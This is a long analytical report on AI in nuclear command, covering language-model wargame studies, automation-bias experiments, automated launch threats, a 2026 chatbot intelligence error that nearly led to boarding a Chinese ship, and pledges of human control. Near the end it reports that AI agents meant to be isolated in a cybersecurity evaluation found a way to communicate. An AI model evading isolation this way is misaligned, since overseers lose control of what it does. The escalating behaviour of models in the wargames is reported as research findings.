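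The first arrangement would solve part of the problem. In 1980 NORAD's staff could not see what their equipment was sending, and software that compared the messages at both ends could have shown them. But people on the spot can also make sense of faults that nobody anticipated. Software helps with this only if it can recognise such faults too, and learned components are least dependable on cases unlike their training data. Maas sees the old conflict continuing in a new form, since operators want to automate for speed but also want to keep parts separate so that they can respond flexibly to errors.

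Identical models would act alike, but their judgments would not be independent. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, argues that subordinates normally obey orders but can question, delay or refuse a few. This stops a mistake or an illegal order from spreading automatically through the force. Replacing these people with obedient machines would make the force faster and more coherent, but an intruder, a plotter or a faulty system would need to control fewer points. In Perrow's terms, automation would settle the conflict in favour of central control. It would remove the kind of freedom Petrov used when he departed from procedure in 1983.

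Designers could try to restore some independence. Dietterich proposes letting AI halt operations when it detects that a team is overconfident or inattentive, much as any sailor on an aircraft carrier can stop flight operations. In nuclear command, this would bring back the always/never dilemma, since the software could also halt a legitimate launch.

Torges borrows other remedies from existing nuclear safeguards: authenticating orders, limiting how much of the force any one point can control, and checking the orders themselves. Commanders have good reason to accept the first two, which protect their control. They tend to resist checks on their own orders, such as requiring a second person's consent or letting subordinates refuse an illegal command. An American president can still order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent.

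## Experiments on AI models and the people who rely on them

How much AI would change nuclear command depends partly on how the software behaves under pressure and how readily people believe it. Researchers can't stage a nuclear crisis to study this, so they have had language models play national leaders, tested whether volunteers follow wrong advice, and asked politicians and the public how they would respond to an automated nuclear threat.

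### Language models as national leaders

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) used five language models to run imaginary countries. Each simulation had eight countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On every turn, the model picked actions for each country from a list of 27, which ranged from a diplomatic visit to a nuclear strike. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict.

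Most of the models escalated even from the peaceful start. They tended to enter arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Escalation often came suddenly and was hard to predict. The researchers cautioned that their instructions to the models had probably influenced the results. The models they tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more detailed simulation, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against one another as leaders of two nuclear superpowers. Payne, of King's College London, ran 21 games, six between each pair of models and one for each model against itself. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

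In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. The wins in the table exclude games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86 per cent of games | Never |
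| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64 per cent | Twice, after simulated accidents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79 per cent | Once, by choice |

Payne had built accidents into the game. A nuclear action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe than the model had chosen, and only the side responsible knew that it was an accident. GPT-5.2 twice chose an action near the top of the scale, and an accident turned it into all-out war. (Some of Payne's footnotes say that the model chose all-out war, but the main text is clear that it did not.)

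The high rate of nuclear use is a poor guide to what real leaders would do, because the rules rewarded escalation. Whichever side took the more severe action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear use damaged both sides' forces, but the victory conditions did not mention deaths. A model that used nuclear weapons may simply have been playing to win. The rules are a weaker explanation for why the models never chose any of their eight options for making concessions, even when they were losing.

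GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in about a sixth of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, such as the fear of a first strike or the possible fall of a government, so time pressure may not have caused all of the difference.

### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested predictability more directly. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers varied which country the model was advising, and in some versions added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible. They gave each version to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

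In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. They recommended threatening to use them 8 to 22 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Payne's figure of 95 per cent is much higher partly because it counts whole games rather than individual answers. An average game in Payne's simulation involved about 31 decisions. If each had carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of the games would have included it. Differences in rules and storylines probably explain much of the remaining gap.

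A model's five answers all agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some of its answers and neither in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 did this on 42 per cent of the prompts and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 13 per cent. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

If a model gave its most common answer 85 per cent of the time on every prompt, all five of its answers would agree on about 44 per cent of prompts, which is close to the actual figure. At least four would agree on about 84 per cent of prompts, but in fact at least four agreed on only 67 per cent. The models must have almost always given the same answer on some prompts and been split almost evenly on others. A user who asked only once could not tell which kind of prompt they had.

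The researchers deliberately introduced some of this variation by shuffling the order of the options and using a setting that lets chance influence the answer. A military could turn that setting down to get more repeatable answers, but this would only hide how close the model was to recommending something else.

The models' answers also depended on the details of the question. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' nuclear policies rather than bias. The extra sentences about survival and a large nuclear strike raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, but had no clear effect on the other five models. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear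 strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

### From player to adviser

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues suggest letting a language model make nuclear decisions, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control those decisions. Militaries are more likely to use AI to sort sensor data or to brief leaders. The simulations provide almost no evidence about a classifier that sorts sensor data, because it does not choose between war and compromise. They are more relevant to a model that drafts options for a briefing, because the order and wording of those options could influence a president.

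Human advisers also disagree, and Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to human experts for comparison. However, a president can hear advisers argue but would normally see only one of the answers a model might have given. Staff could quickly ask the model several times and show the president how the answers varied, but a leader with ten minutes to decide might not know what to do with a split result.

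Payne's games also show that a good record can mislead. Someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have judged it restrained, perhaps too restrained to win. The other models misjudged it in the same way during play. In two games with deadlines, Gemini's written reasoning cited GPT-5.2's past restraint just before GPT-5.2 launched a massive nuclear attack. A military that tested a briefing model only in calm conditions could make the same error. The peacetime record of false alarms is similarly weak evidence about a crisis.

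Rivera and colleagues warn that leaders who depend on a model's advice might follow it with little thought, so that the model's output would in effect determine their decisions. The likelihood of this depends more on the people than on the model.

### Following a wrong recommendation

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and said whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most of these ten rounds, they received a recommendation after answering and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right, whether it supposedly came from AI or a human analyst, and whether they described its source as extensively tested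 or still in training.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. This figure includes people who sensibly accepted a correct recommendation, so it measures willingness to rely on advice, not automation bias itself. When AI advised them, people who knew least about AI changed an estimated 20 per cent of their answers. The estimate was 25 per cent for people with moderate knowledge and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. That is plausible, but the evidence about the most knowledgeable people is limited because only 25 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

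People who were better at the task relied less on the AI's advice. Those who got every practice round right changed 18 per cent of their answers on its advice, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got every round wrong. People also changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds combined time pressure with pictures that hid more of the aircraft, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from haste.

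Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. They measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where anyone could check the AI's recommendation against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI's advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 3.9 per cent | 9.0 per cent |
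| Estimated chance of doing so when the AI was wrong | 8.3 per cent | 18.2 per cent |

The lower rate among cadets remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for knowledge of AI, trust in it, practice scores, age and sex. They suggest that military education, including West Point's teaching on AI, may explain the difference, but they did not test this. People who choose a military academy may already differ from other students, and fewer than half of the cadets who received the invitation took part. The public also took the survey three years earlier than the cadets, before the boom in chatbots.

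Cadets followed AI about as often as they followed a human analyst, but they changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as "extensively tested" as when it was described as still in training. Kahn and colleagues regard this as good judgement, and normally it would be, but in the experiment both sources were wrong equally often. A military would describe any classifier in its warning system as extensively tested, even though nobody could have tested it on a real nuclear attack.

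Reliability can encourage automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people missed more of a machine's errors when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This matters for a nuclear warning classifier, which might be right for years before its first serious mistake.

People can also reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew did not believe it. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but this figure is hard to interpret. The number of rounds they counted is close to the total in which AI gave any advice, so the figure seems to include people who had no reason to change their first answer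 because it was already right.

No experiment of this kind has yet shown how a nuclear warning crew would behave. Cadets classifying pictures in a 12-minute survey had no sensor data to compare, no colleagues to consult and nothing at stake. Warning officers also know that almost every alarm is false, so the cadets' error rate can't simply be used to estimate the share of false alarms a crew would accept. Working analysts can make similar errors, judging by the 2026 intelligence report about a Chinese ship's cargo that Keating (2026) discusses in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*. The surveys also tested only whether people followed a wrong recommendation, not whether they would miss a threat because the software had failed to report it.

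### Automated launch threats

A government might give a machine authority over nuclear weapons to frighten an opponent. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether this would work. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Britain belongs to NATO, which has promised to defend Estonia. In the scenario, President Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces there.

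Participants first read a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO ignored the warning. In one version Putin controlled the launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early warning sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would carry out the threat and said how strongly they supported defying it.

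| Participants | Did automation make a launch seem more likely? | Did it reduce support for defying the threat? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Yes | No clear effect |
| 117 members of parliament, 2024 | No clear effect | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) later wrote in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article for a general audience, that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down. That claim fits the results for the first group of participants but is too strong for the other two. Members of parliament put the chance of a launch at 39 per cent whether Putin or a computer controlled it, and the average member still leaned towards defying the automated threat.

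Oddly, automation made members of parliament more cautious without making a launch seem more likely to them. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer. The members might also have found backing down easier to justify to voters if the threat was unprecedented. A sample of 117 is too small to settle the question. The surveys also assumed that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was switched on, but a real government would struggle to prove this to its enemies.

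### A reason to tighten coupling

Schwartz and Horowitz base their argument on the economist Thomas Schelling's theory of brinkmanship. Schelling compared a nuclear standoff to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader who makes a nuclear threat can still back down, and the opponent may expect this because carrying out the threat could be suicidal.

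Suppose a country would gain *B* by defying a threat and lose *L* in a nuclear attack, and believes that the chance of an attack is *q*. It should back down if

*q* × *L* > *B*.

If the loss would be a hundred times the gain, the country should back down once *q* exceeds 1 per cent. Automation could raise *q* by removing the leader's chance to reconsider. A government that wanted to make its threats more believable would therefore have a reason to tighten coupling.

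In Perrow's examples, tight coupling was a drawback that a sensible operator would want to reduce, but in brinkmanship it would be the purpose of the design. Engineers could add an override to stop a mistaken launch, but an opponent who knew about it would have less reason to believe the threat. The surveys provide slight evidence for this. Participants in the first survey read that a computer would make the final decision, while the second survey omitted that sentence. Only the first survey found a clear effect on the public's willingness to defy Russia.

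The system in the surveys would also be more dangerous than Perimeter, the Soviet system for guaranteeing retaliation. Perimeter looked for signs that nuclear weapons had already exploded on Soviet territory, such as radiation and shock waves, and checked whether it could still reach the leadership. The hypothetical Russian system would launch as soon as its sensors reported missiles or aircraft, so a false alarm could start a nuclear war even if no one had fired at Russia. If NATO countries automated their response too, the two systems could react to each other before anyone realized the first report was wrong.

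A government would have to weigh these dangers against its gain in bargaining power. The first group of participants thought that an accidental launch was 13 percentage points more likely with automation. That might frighten an opponent into giving way, but it might also discourage a government from automating if it feared losing control of its own weapons. Explicit threats of either kind also increased public support for British military spending, which Russia would not want. And since members of parliament did not find the automated threat more credible, Schwartz and Horowitz concluded that the incentive to automate is "somewhat limited". But much of the harm from an accident would fall on people outside the country making the threat, the bystanders to whom Perrow gave the most weight.

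### Which of Perrow's marks the experiments measure

The experiments provide some evidence on four of Perrow's 14 marks of complexity and tight coupling.

| Mark | What the experiments measure | What a working system would add |
|---|---|---|
| Limited understanding | How often a model's answers change, and how badly others predict its behaviour | The errors that a particular model makes with real warnings |
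| Indirect information | How often people abandon a correct judgement because of a wrong recommendation | Whether a crew notices when the software and the sensors disagree |
| No delays | How models behave in games with deadlines | How a crew and a president use the minutes they have |
| Designed-in buffers | How people respond to a threat that no leader can stop | Whether an override works when someone needs it |

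Payne's and Rivera's simulations also contain feedback loops, because each country reacts to the others, but the researchers wrote the rules for those reactions. The other marks depend on how a military builds and staffs its system. A survey can't show whether two warning systems share a faulty component, whether retraining a classifier changes its output to another program, or whether anyone on duty could replace the specialist who understands the classifier.

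A laboratory experiment includes only the connections that its designers thought of, so it can miss the ones that cause a system accident. In June 1980, NORAD's officers were competent and the sensors were working, so testing either separately would not have shown that a faulty chip could set off an alert at another headquarters. To look for such connections, a military would have to run its software, crews and communications together and introduce faults without warning the crews. Testing a separate copy would be safer than testing the live system, but the copy might lack the connection that causes the accident.

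## AI in military and nuclear command so far

An experiment can miss the connection that causes an accident, so evidence from actual military use of AI matters too. Governments publish little about AI inside nuclear command, and most of the public evidence up to December 2026 comes from conventional wars and ordinary computer networks. The most useful case is a near miss in the spring of 2026, when a chatbot's mistake almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

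### What governments have revealed

*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) describes nuclear operations as "taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's plans for AI. The Pentagon was making some progress, such as in using AI to defend nuclear command against hackers, but it was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that AI is also used to test whether an enemy's AI could crack military networks and even nuclear codes. By Perrow's criteria, these are among the safer uses, provided that engineers check the results before changing a live system.

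Isabelle Williams describes a faster change in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, a September 2026 article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative. She writes that militaries already use AI for intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, and that it could therefore influence how leaders interpret a warning or judge an enemy's intentions.

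The two accounts differ mainly in what they count as part of the nuclear system. AI can shape nuclear decisions even if the Pentagon gives nuclear AI a low priority, because a president's advisers read much of the same intelligence as everyone else. But Williams's examples come from conventional wars, in Ukraine and Iran, so they are better evidence of how AI could affect nuclear command than of how it already has.

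Commanders describe AI as an aid to human decisions. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would help his staff make sense of more data more quickly, but that it must never make nuclear decisions for them. Evidence from other nuclear states is thinner. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests that the Chinese military published for suppliers in 2023 and 2024, covering areas including command, surveillance and targeting. Although these requests are good evidence of what the military wants, they are only weak evidence of what it has put into service.

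| Use of AI | Public evidence | Still secret |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting nuclear networks and codes | American work is under way | Which systems it covers and what flaws it has found |
| Sorting warning data | A company was developing software for the US Space Force in 2024 | Whether warning crews use it, and how often it is wrong |
| Intelligence and planning | American forces used AI for both in the Iran war | How much AI-assisted material reaches nuclear briefings |
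| Launch decisions | Officials in most nuclear states promise human control | Whether any state has automated part of the process |

Because of this secrecy, the lack of any reported nuclear accident involving AI is weak evidence of safety. Even the Pentagon may not have complete information about its own AI. The office it chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to a GAO audit reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

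### The Chinese ship

CNN revealed the near miss on 18 September 2026, several months after it happened. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe an intelligence report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran. It alleged that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, and Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) both summarise CNN's account of what followed:

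1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command took intelligence about the ship's manifest, its list of cargo, and put it into a chatbot. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot combined it with open sources and classified intercepts, and misidentified the cargo as nuclear components.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, then circulated it.
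4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board, and aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report. They discovered the chatbot's mistake and called the operation off.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. It was unclear whether the analyst had used a commercial or government chatbot. The Pentagon and the Pacific headquarters did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

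One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", but several more things would have had to go wrong first. The crew might have resisted, or China might have retaliated, but China might also have only protested angrily. Still, armed Americans boarding a Chinese ship on false grounds would have been a serious confrontation between two nuclear powers.

### Component failure or system accident?

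On the public evidence, the incident was closer to a component failure than to a system accident. Chatbots are well known for stating falsehoods confidently, and the events that followed this one's false statement were predictable. The analyst wrote a report, the report alarmed its readers, and the military reacted as it would to any credible sign of smuggled nuclear parts. Nobody was baffled by what was happening, as the operators at Three Mile Island had been.

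The best argument for calling it a system accident is that the analyst's two uses of AI interacted. The first produced the error, and the second removed the signs that might have made a reader doubt it. A standard format helps busy officers find what they need, and they had learned to trust reports that looked like this one. In Perrow's terms, the format was indirect information, because readers used it to judge how carefully someone had checked the contents.

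But a manager could have foreseen this interaction, and people could produce a similar one without AI. Keating quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford. She says bad analysts have always failed to explain where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment and harder to see its sources.

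Leveson's account of accidents fits better than either of Perrow's categories. The officials who launched the aircraft were mistaken about the ship, and gave orders that might have been sensible if they had been right.

During NORAD's false alarms of June 1980, the missile counts on the screens changed without any pattern, which helped officers dismiss them. The report on the ship, by contrast, was coherent and looked normal. A language model's error may therefore be harder to notice than the faults that interested Perrow, even if its cause is simpler.

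### The buffer that worked

The operation avoided disaster because there was time to stop it. Preparing a boarding takes long enough for somebody to reread the evidence, and commanders can recall aircraft and boarding parties until the last moment. The operation was loosely coupled, though it became less so as forces neared the ship.

Keating points out that CNN's account does not show how officials discovered the error. If a standing rule required a review before any boarding, the military had designed the buffer in and can expect it to work again. If one official happened to feel uneasy, as Petrov did in 1983, the military was lucky. Aircraft were already flying, which suggests that any formal review came very late.

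Officers assessing a missile warning have three or four minutes, too little time to trace a claim back through a chatbot to a cargo list. But satellites and radars would contradict a false claim about a missile launch within minutes, while no sensor could see inside the ship's hold.

The incident is therefore better evidence of how a nuclear crisis might begin than of how a false warning might be accepted as real. During the Cold War, NORAD reportedly counted intelligence about the enemy's intentions as one of its three sources of evidence. If American forces had boarded the ship and a faulty sensor had then indicated Chinese missiles, officers would have had a reason to believe the warning.

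A bombing on the first day of the Iran war shows what can happen with less slack. American forces struck a school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating reports that the likely cause was outdated data in the Maven targeting system, and that Maven helped American forces strike 1,000 targets that day. That averages one every 86 seconds, although many teams worked in parallel and had probably chosen some targets beforehand. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir has since changed the system to re-examine the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation.

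AI can also use up slack by producing more reports than people can check. Suppose, for illustration, that analysts write 100 reports a week, 2 per cent of which contain a serious error, and that reviewers can check 80. If the reviewers catch every error in the reports they check, an average of 0.4 faulty reports a week reach commanders. Now suppose AI lets the analysts write 400 reports a week and halves the error rate. The reviewers can still check only 80, so 320 go out unchecked, and an average of 3.2 of those are faulty. Commanders then receive eight times as many faulty reports, even though the error rate has fallen. The military could avoid this by hiring more reviewers or by checking the most dangerous reports first.

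### Ding's rival explanation

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that normal accident theory and high reliability theory both start their explanations of accidents at too late a stage. In *Machine Failing* he argues that the causes of many military software accidents date from when officials specify and buy the software, years before anyone uses it.

Militaries have usually bought software by the waterfall method. Officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the program, and the people who will use it try it out near the end. Ding argues that this produces confusing displays and hides weaknesses that only users would find. By the time users report a hazard, correcting it is slow and expensive. His introductory example is the Patriot battery that failed to intercept a Scud at Dhahran in 1991. Its developers had not expected crews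 to run the computer for as long as they did.

Three of his four main cases are accidents. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. In the 1970s an engineer at RCA, the contractor, had fought for a display showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without one, sailors had to calculate the change in their heads from readings taken at different moments, and on the day they had about four minutes. On this account, the crew's error is better explained by a poor display than by a refusal to accept a machine's good advice.

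Three of the Patriot batteries' 12 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq were friendly fire incidents. Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide. A battery also locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Exercises had already shown that the Patriot was bad at telling friends from enemies.

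The third accident Ding discusses is the collision of the destroyer John S. McCain with an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, which killed ten sailors. The navigation system's backup mode let several stations take over the steering, and the crew became confused about which station controlled which propeller. The Navy had replaced mechanical throttles with touch screens without consulting its own experts on how people use controls. Crews surveyed afterwards by the Navy overwhelmingly preferred the throttles.

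The fourth case is a success. The US Air Force used software from Kessel Run, its own development unit, to plan the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, which flew out more than 120,000 people. Kessel Run develops software in short cycles and gets feedback from users in each one. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the unit's engineers made several fixes within 12 hours while talking with users.

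Perrow's theory still explains parts of these accidents. The Aegis system may have reassigned the airliner's track number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier, so that sailors who asked about the old number got the wrong aircraft's altitude. In Iraq, Patriot radars working close together could produce false missile tracks. Both are hidden interactions of the kind Perrow described. Ding replies that designers should have foreseen the track-number problem and made the computer alert the crew, and that the false tracks explain only the loss of the F/A-18.

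Ding's evidence is most persuasive where somebody recorded the hazard before the accident. Congress's auditors finished their interviews about weak testing of Aegis by March 1988, before the Vincennes fired, so hindsight cannot have influenced what people told them. The theory's weakness is its small sample of three accidents and one success, all American. The waterfall method was so common that it probably also produced a great deal of military software that never hurt anyone, so it cannot explain on its own why these systems failed. Ding suggests only that poor purchasing is sometimes why a military ends up with the complex, tightly coupled systems that worried Perrow.

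### Does Ding explain the ship incident?

Ding's theory fits the ship incident better than Perrow's in one important respect, because people knew about the hazard beforehand. According to Schuler, CNN found that different parts of the military used different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced a strategy to create an "AI-first" force. Senior officials had therefore decided to spread the technology quickly before settling how to check it, which is the kind of early decision Ding wants investigators to examine.

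Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, drew a similar conclusion. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they asked for independent inspectors to investigate the ship and Minab incidents and to find out whether there had been others the public had not heard about. The last request may be the most useful, because a count of such errors could show how often they occur, which a single leaked near miss cannot.

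The rest of Ding's theory fits less well. The waterfall method probably played little part in the chatbot's development, since the companies that make chatbots release new versions often and constantly hear from users. The analyst also had a tool that was easy to use, not an awkward display, and it made a wrong answer look finished. More feedback from users might not have helped, because this user may have been perfectly satisfied. The officers who read the report had the most to lose, and they did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo.

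Perrow's theory better explains why the error did no harm, since the operation had enough slack for officials to stop it. He and Ding answer different questions, and a government could act on both answers by setting standards before it adopts a tool and leaving time for a second check once the tool is in use.

Ding doubts that his own remedy, a method of continuous releases without firm requirements at the start, suits systems with stakes as high as those of nuclear command. He agrees with Leveson on this point.

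### When AI speeds up repairs

AI can also disturb a system that contains no AI. In November 2026 the US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, suffered an outage. The Associated Press (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reports that the director of national intelligence attributed the outage to the patching of software flaws that AI had found. Organisations were hurrying to install many patches before attackers could exploit the flaws.

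If the director was right, a safeguard caused the failure, as the zirconium sheet did at the Fermi reactor. Without a technical account, outsiders cannot tell whether one bad patch caused it or several patches interacted. The case matters for nuclear command because cybersecurity is one of the few nuclear uses of AI that analysts have confirmed. A government that took Leveson's advice and kept AI out of its command system could still face a large number of AI-discovered flaws in its ordinary software.

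The risk grows with the number of patches. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, independently of the others, a network that installs 50 a year has about a 5 per cent chance of at least one outage that year. With 1,000 patches the chance is 63 per cent. Engineers can reduce the risk by testing each patch on a copy of the network first, but testing takes time, and an enemy with similar AI may find the flaw before the patch is installed. As attackers get faster, engineers have less time to test.

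During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A military that used several AI agents to check each other's work would have to test whether they were independent, just as the Air Force should have tested the telephone circuits to Thule.

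### Promises of human control

Governments have responded to the prospect of AI in nuclear command mainly by promising to keep humans in charge. The best-known promise came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call China's agreement a valuable first step but say much remains to be done.

| Commitment | What people must control | Force |
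|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Actions critical to informing nuclear decisions or carrying them out | Political promise |
| United States and China, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | Actions that carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons | Statement of national policy in law |
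| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Nuclear command systems that contain AI | Recommendation to states |
| Presidents Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Military decisions made with AI, by one American account | No published text |

The most recent commitment is the vaguest. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). China's account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

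Presidential policy can also change quickly. In June 2026 Trump signed a new memorandum on AI in national security, and the senators criticised the revocation of Biden's 2024 memorandum. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* explains that the new memorandum directs agencies to adopt AI faster and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. The memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than an outside regulator, accountable for AI.

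The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) stresses that the systems must also be robust and controllable. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) sees the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as signs that the administration has become more careful. The wording of the 2025 act is more durable than any memorandum because only Congress can repeal it.

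### Do the promises loosen coupling?

These commitments specify who decides whether to launch, but none of them gives anyone more time. A president who must decide personally has the same few minutes as before, because the missiles take just as long to arrive.

Promises of human control may also keep coupling from becoming tighter. An automatic launcher would remove the pause in which a leader can doubt a warning, and a government that keeps its promise cannot build one. The promises also make it harder to use automation as a threat, because a leader who promised human control and then handed a launch decision to a machine would be admitting to breaking an agreement. These are real benefits, although they only preserve the slack that already exists.

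Nobody can check whether a government allows a computer to send a launch order, because satellites cannot detect this. Each government has to rely on the other's word, which it will trust least in a crisis.

Human control is also a weak protection against bad information. The ship incident met any ordinary standard of human control, because a person wrote the report and other people read it, sent the aircraft and called them back. Williams argues that it is unclear what meaningful control would mean if leaders depended on AI's assessments, or if AI sped up events so much that they needed it to keep up. Shanahan similarly warns that AI spread across nuclear command and the systems around it could give leaders false confidence in what they know. The 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France is the most useful here because it covers the actions that inform a decision, but an analyst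 could approve a chatbot's answer without checking it and still claim to have kept the promise.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into working safeguards. The ship incident suggests two possible safeguards. A label showing that a chatbot had identified the cargo would have given the officers a reason to look at the evidence sooner. A rule that no operation against a nuclear-armed country may be based on a single AI-assisted finding would have required a second source before the aircraft took off. Both measures reduce complexity by making a hidden connection visible. The second also loosens coupling by creating a pause, though this would sometimes let a real shipment escape.

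In nuclear warning, the equivalent would be a rule that leaders launch only on evidence that people have had time to check. With missiles half an hour away, such a rule comes close to giving up launch on warning. Governments that want to keep that option have a reason to prefer promises about who makes the launch decision.

### Fail-safe reviews

Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to hold regular fail-safe reviews. These are independent examinations of nuclear weapons and connected systems that look for ways the weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. She argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that systems behave largely as designed and can be tested adequately. She also argues that the people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear officials don't understand advanced AI.

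A review addresses complexity more directly than a promise of human control does. Reviewers could trace which warning and intelligence reports depend on the same model, and find common-mode connections that no single office can see. They could also use Leveson's method to look for dangers that can arise even when nothing fails. A state could conduct such a review in secret, without waiting for a treaty or trusting a rival.

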